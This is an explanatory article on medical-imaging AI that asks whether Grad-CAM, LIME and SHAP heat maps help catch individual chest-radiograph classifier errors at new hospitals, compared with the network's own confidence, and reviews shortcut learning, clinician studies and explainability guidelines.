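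## Chest radiographs from three sites: Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP against the model's own confidence

Hospitals often use classifiers trained on another hospital's images. Developers may show a heat map beside each prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested part of this assumption on chest radiographs from three sites. They measured whether heat maps could identify individual errors at a new hospital, and whether they added any information beyond the network's own confidence.

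Radiograph classifiers often perform worse when used at a new hospital, partly because they have learned shortcuts specific to the old one. COVID-19 classifiers are an extreme case, and one where heat maps did help.

### Letters on a radiograph

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier using the kind of data several developers had used. The positive radiographs came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the label. The network did well on new images from the same collections but lost half its predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain.

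Heat maps made with expected gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters affected the network's output, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph and measured the change in the log-odds of COVID-19, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the network's probability.

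The swap raised the log-odds by 13.85 for the negative radiograph, which multiplies the odds by about a million. It lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one, which divides the odds by about 280. The control was to swap 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative radiograph's log-odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive radiograph's more. The published figures come from one pair of radiographs, but the control makes them much better evidence than the maps alone.

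A test at another hospital doesn't necessarily expose a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative radiographs in the Spanish data too, so some of the performance that remained on that data may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches patients. But the developers of the original COVID-19 classifiers had published heat maps. They published only one to three each (DeGrave, 2024, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*), too few to reveal a pattern.

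Researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that detect a known property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tested whether they could separate a dataset's positive radiographs from its negative ones. The networks could do this in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts based on properties that weren't tested.

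DeGrave and colleagues could compare many heat maps, form a suspicion and test it by editing images, but a doctor with one patient has only one heat map and needs to know whether that patient's prediction is wrong.

### Two networks and 303,768 decisions

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center, a US research hospital. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network that ends in global average pooling, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. A radiograph can show several diseases at once, so each network gives every finding its own probability instead of using softmax to divide 100% among them. Each decision is a yes or no for one finding on one radiograph.

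| Site | Radiographs | Findings | Decisions per network | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, USA (training hospital) | 21,834 | 12 | 262,008 | Radiology reports |
| Stanford, USA | 720 | 8 | 5,760 | Three or five radiologists |
| Hanoi, Vietnam (two hospitals) | 3,000 | 12 | 36,000 | Five radiologists |

Of the 303,768 decisions, 86% are from the training hospital. The main analysis also uses only flags, which are decisions that a finding is present. DenseNet-121 raised 480 flags at Stanford and 1,160 in Hanoi, and the transformer raised 679 and 1,502. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

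A flag depends on a threshold t, which the researchers set separately for each finding on NIH validation images. The decision margin is the distance between the network's probability p and this threshold, measured in log-odds:

m = log [p / (1 − p)] − log [t / (1 − t)]

If the threshold is 0.2 and the network gives a probability of 0.5, the margin is 0 − (−1.39) = 1.39. A positive margin produces a flag, and a larger one means more confidence. The researchers also measured confidence by the gap between the network's probabilities for a radiograph and for its mirror image.

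### Anatomical enrichment

To compare maps with confidence, the researchers had to turn each map into a number. They chose anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If 80% of the attribution falls in a region that covers half the image, the enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and the highest possible score for a region this size is 2. Dividing by area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. In a closer shot where the chest covers 64% of the image, the same 80% gives 1.25.

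A separate program outlined the lungs and heart, and the researchers drew a slightly enlarged boundary around them. On average, this region contained 96% to 99% of each area that radiologists had marked as diseased.

Enrichment is a coarse measure of plausibility. It should fall if a network relies on letters in the corner of the image, but a map that highlights the healthy lung can score as well as one that highlights the diseased lung. Some of the COVID-19 shortcuts, such as the outline of the heart, would also lie mostly inside the region.

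Before the analysis, the researchers fixed three hypotheses:

1. For the same finding, maps concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong flags have lower enrichment than correct ones.
3. At a new hospital, adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves the detection of errors.

### Where radiologists point

Stanford's radiographs come with a localisation benchmark, CheXlocalize, that allows a direct comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others independently marked the single point that best represented it. On 520 findings, the radiologists' points fell inside the reference outlines 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map from DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for that from the transformer.

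Hit rates varied widely between findings. DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at NIH, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi. The heart is relatively easy to hit because it is large and always in much the same place.

The benchmark's developers had seen a similar gap when they tested seven kinds of heat map, including integrated gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, with groups of 30 networks. Grad-CAM generally located findings best, but its average hit rate over ten findings was 29.4% lower than the radiologists', with the largest gap for lung lesions. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

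A classifier can also be accurate when its map misses what it detects. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the same developers' classifier had an AUROC of 0.969, yet the map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. They couldn't tell whether the networks or the maps caused the misses, and even a faithful map will miss the device if the network relies on something next to it. Poor localisation is a good reason not to use the map to find a lesion, but it doesn't show whether the map can help detect the classifier's mistakes.

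### Right and wrong flags look alike

Chapagai and colleagues tested this by computing each score's AUROC for separating correct flags from wrong ones. The last column shows how much the AUROC changed when they added enrichment to a combination of the margin and the mirror-image gap:

| Network and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
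| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment performed close to chance except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. The largest gain from adding enrichment to the margin was 0.005, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

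The margin isn't a very good error detector either, but it is useful. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

The likely reason is that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a true positive. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1. DenseNet-121's maps also only rearrange the class score over the image, but this doesn't explain the result by itself, because the location of the evidence could still have been informative. For flags, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin, so it could have added information that the margin lacked.

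The pattern was different for findings that the networks missed. For DenseNet-121, enrichment had an AUROC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These values are far enough below 0.5 to be informative in reverse, because missed findings had *more* concentrated maps than correctly cleared ones. They were near misses, in which real evidence in the chest fell just short of the threshold. The margin already detected most of them, with AUROCs between 0.697 and 0.842.

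When the researchers refitted the combination with labelled cases from each site, enrichment helped somewhat with missed findings. It raised the AUROC by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. They added this analysis after the planned ones, so the gains need confirmation.

### A relation that changed direction

The drop of 0.023 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi means that adding the heat map made error detection worse. The combined score was a logistic regression, fitted on half of the NIH test patients:

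chance that the flag is correct = σ(b₀ + b₁ · margin + b₂ · mirror gap + b₃ · enrichment)

where σ turns any number into a probability. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, so b₃ came out at −0.071. An enrichment one standard deviation above average therefore lowered the odds that a flag was correct by about 7%. When the researchers refitted the regression in Hanoi, b₃ was +0.348, which raises the odds by about 42%. A detector calibrated at NIH thus adjusted the score in the wrong direction in Hanoi. Even with the right sign, enrichment gave no clear gain there for flags (+0.009, with a margin of error that includes zero).

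Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of findings rather than the maps. Suppose a hospital has 100 flags for an enlarged heart, each with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 for another finding, each with 1.4. Within each finding, correct and incorrect flags have the same enrichment. If 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the others are correct, the AUROC for all flags together is 0.40. At a second hospital, where 60 of the heart flags and 40 of the others are correct, it is 0.60.

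The real data fit this account. Within single findings, DenseNet-121's typical AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer than the 0.484 and 0.618 for all flags. Chapagai and colleagues also suggest other causes. NIH's labels come from a program that searched radiology reports, so some "wrong" flags may be real findings that the labels missed. The Hanoi radiographs were all taken with the X-ray beam passing from back to front, while almost two in five of those from NIH were taken from front to back.

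Whatever the cause, a hospital can't know in advance how often the network will be wrong about each finding. At Stanford, the share of real cases of fluid in the lungs that DenseNet-121 flagged (its sensitivity) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one case in 121. The network still ranked radiographs with fluid above those without it fairly well (AUROC 0.83), so the problem was mainly the threshold for flagging it.

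The maps changed between hospitals. For DenseNet-121, enrichment fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and it rose for none. This supports the first hypothesis, but only for that network, because the transformer's enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others. Software that tracks such averages might detect that the images have changed, but not whether the decisions have become less reliable.

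### How far LIME and SHAP agreed

Grad-CAM could have been at fault, so the researchers repeated the test with LIME and SHAP on up to 500 flagged radiographs per site. They ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each radiograph and estimated SHAP values with expected gradients.

Replacing Grad-CAM with LIME or SHAP didn't make the safeguard work. For DenseNet-121, both methods' AUROCs changed in the same direction as Grad-CAM's. LIME's was 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP's was 0.454 and 0.556. At Stanford, LIME scored 0.411, so its more plausible maps tended to accompany wrong flags. For the transformer, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at all three sites.

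The three methods agreed much less about individual flags. The researchers measured this with the rank correlation of their enrichment values, where 1 means the same order:

| Methods compared | DenseNet-121 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66–0.79 | 0.08–0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06–0.45 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06–0.45 | 0.08–0.22 |

The repeated ranges cover both comparisons together. A doctor who switched from Grad-CAM to LIME could easily get a different impression of the same decision. The correlations may overstate the agreement, since two maps can have equal enrichment but highlight different lungs. Grad-CAM was a poor choice for the transformer, even though its maps for both networks passed a weight randomisation test. Passing that test therefore doesn't guarantee that a map is useful.

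### Limits of the three-site study

The study measures only how concentrated each map is on the chest. Measuring whether the map matches the specific finding might work better. So might measuring the disagreement between methods, which Chapagai and colleagues suggest testing. They also didn't use the relevance propagation methods designed for transformers. Some of Stanford's figures are imprecise because the site had few cases, including only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs.

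They didn't test ABC, which gets extra information by running the network again on altered images, so the negative result for enrichment doesn't apply to it. A similar test of ABC should use data from real hospitals and compare ABC with the network's own confidence.

No radiologists looked at the maps in this study either. A trained reader might notice something that a single number doesn't show, such as a highlighted rib next to a supposed tumour. The results of other experiments on how people respond to explanations are not encouraging.

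### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately showed clinicians a biased model. The Hospitalist reports that hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

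Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI as a baseline, and later six with AI predictions. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline with the standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model's predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not offset the harm. The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions, so it doesn't measure what the explanations alone contributed.

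The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In the three-site study, wrong flags mostly came with plausible maps, which gave a reader little to notice. In the survey, the maps were implausible, and clinicians still didn't recover their accuracy. The survey used written cases, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients or have less time to study a map.

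Explanations don't seem to add much when the model is good, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. Predictions also accounted for most of the benefit with retinal photographs. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, so there is little reliable evidence for or against explanations.

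### Should medicine require explanations?

Guidelines still recommend explainability. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus of 117 experts from 50 countries, includes it among six guiding principles for trustworthy AI in healthcare. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes that the guideline doesn't require explanations for every system, but recommends discussing the need for them before development starts.

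*Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a recent review, goes further and calls explainability "a clinical and ethical imperative", even though explanations may be unstable or misleading. It relies on a clinician's presence to limit the harm from such explanations. The study of the biased model is direct evidence against this safeguard, because every participant was a clinician.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations offer false reassurance about individual patients. Chapagai and colleagues cite this argument and consider their results consistent with it, since a flag with a plausible map was not noticeably more likely to be correct. People who share this view generally prefer to base trust on rigorous testing, including prospective studies of whether patients benefit.

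Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate using explanations to audit a model from using them to check individual predictions. The COVID-19 case supports auditing a model before it reaches patients, when researchers can examine many maps and test their suspicions. It also shows that external testing may not be enough, because some shortcuts work at the new hospital too. The evidence for showing a map with each prediction as a check is much weaker. A rule that requires only "explainability" could be met by showing these maps, without anyone auditing the model.

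Some recent proposals are more specific. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the features behind correct and incorrect predictions, and warns that the two sets may overlap, as they did in the chest radiographs. *Evaluating Explainability* assesses explanations for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. The US Food and Drug Administration contributed to it but did not adopt it as policy. Putting plausibility before fidelity seems risky, because a faithful map of a network that relies on a shortcut could fail the plausibility check.

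Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals able to label some of their own cases use them to reset the thresholds and check the confidence scores before trying to calibrate a heat-map check. At Stanford, a lower threshold could have caught many of the missed cases of fluid in the lungs, but with more false alarms.
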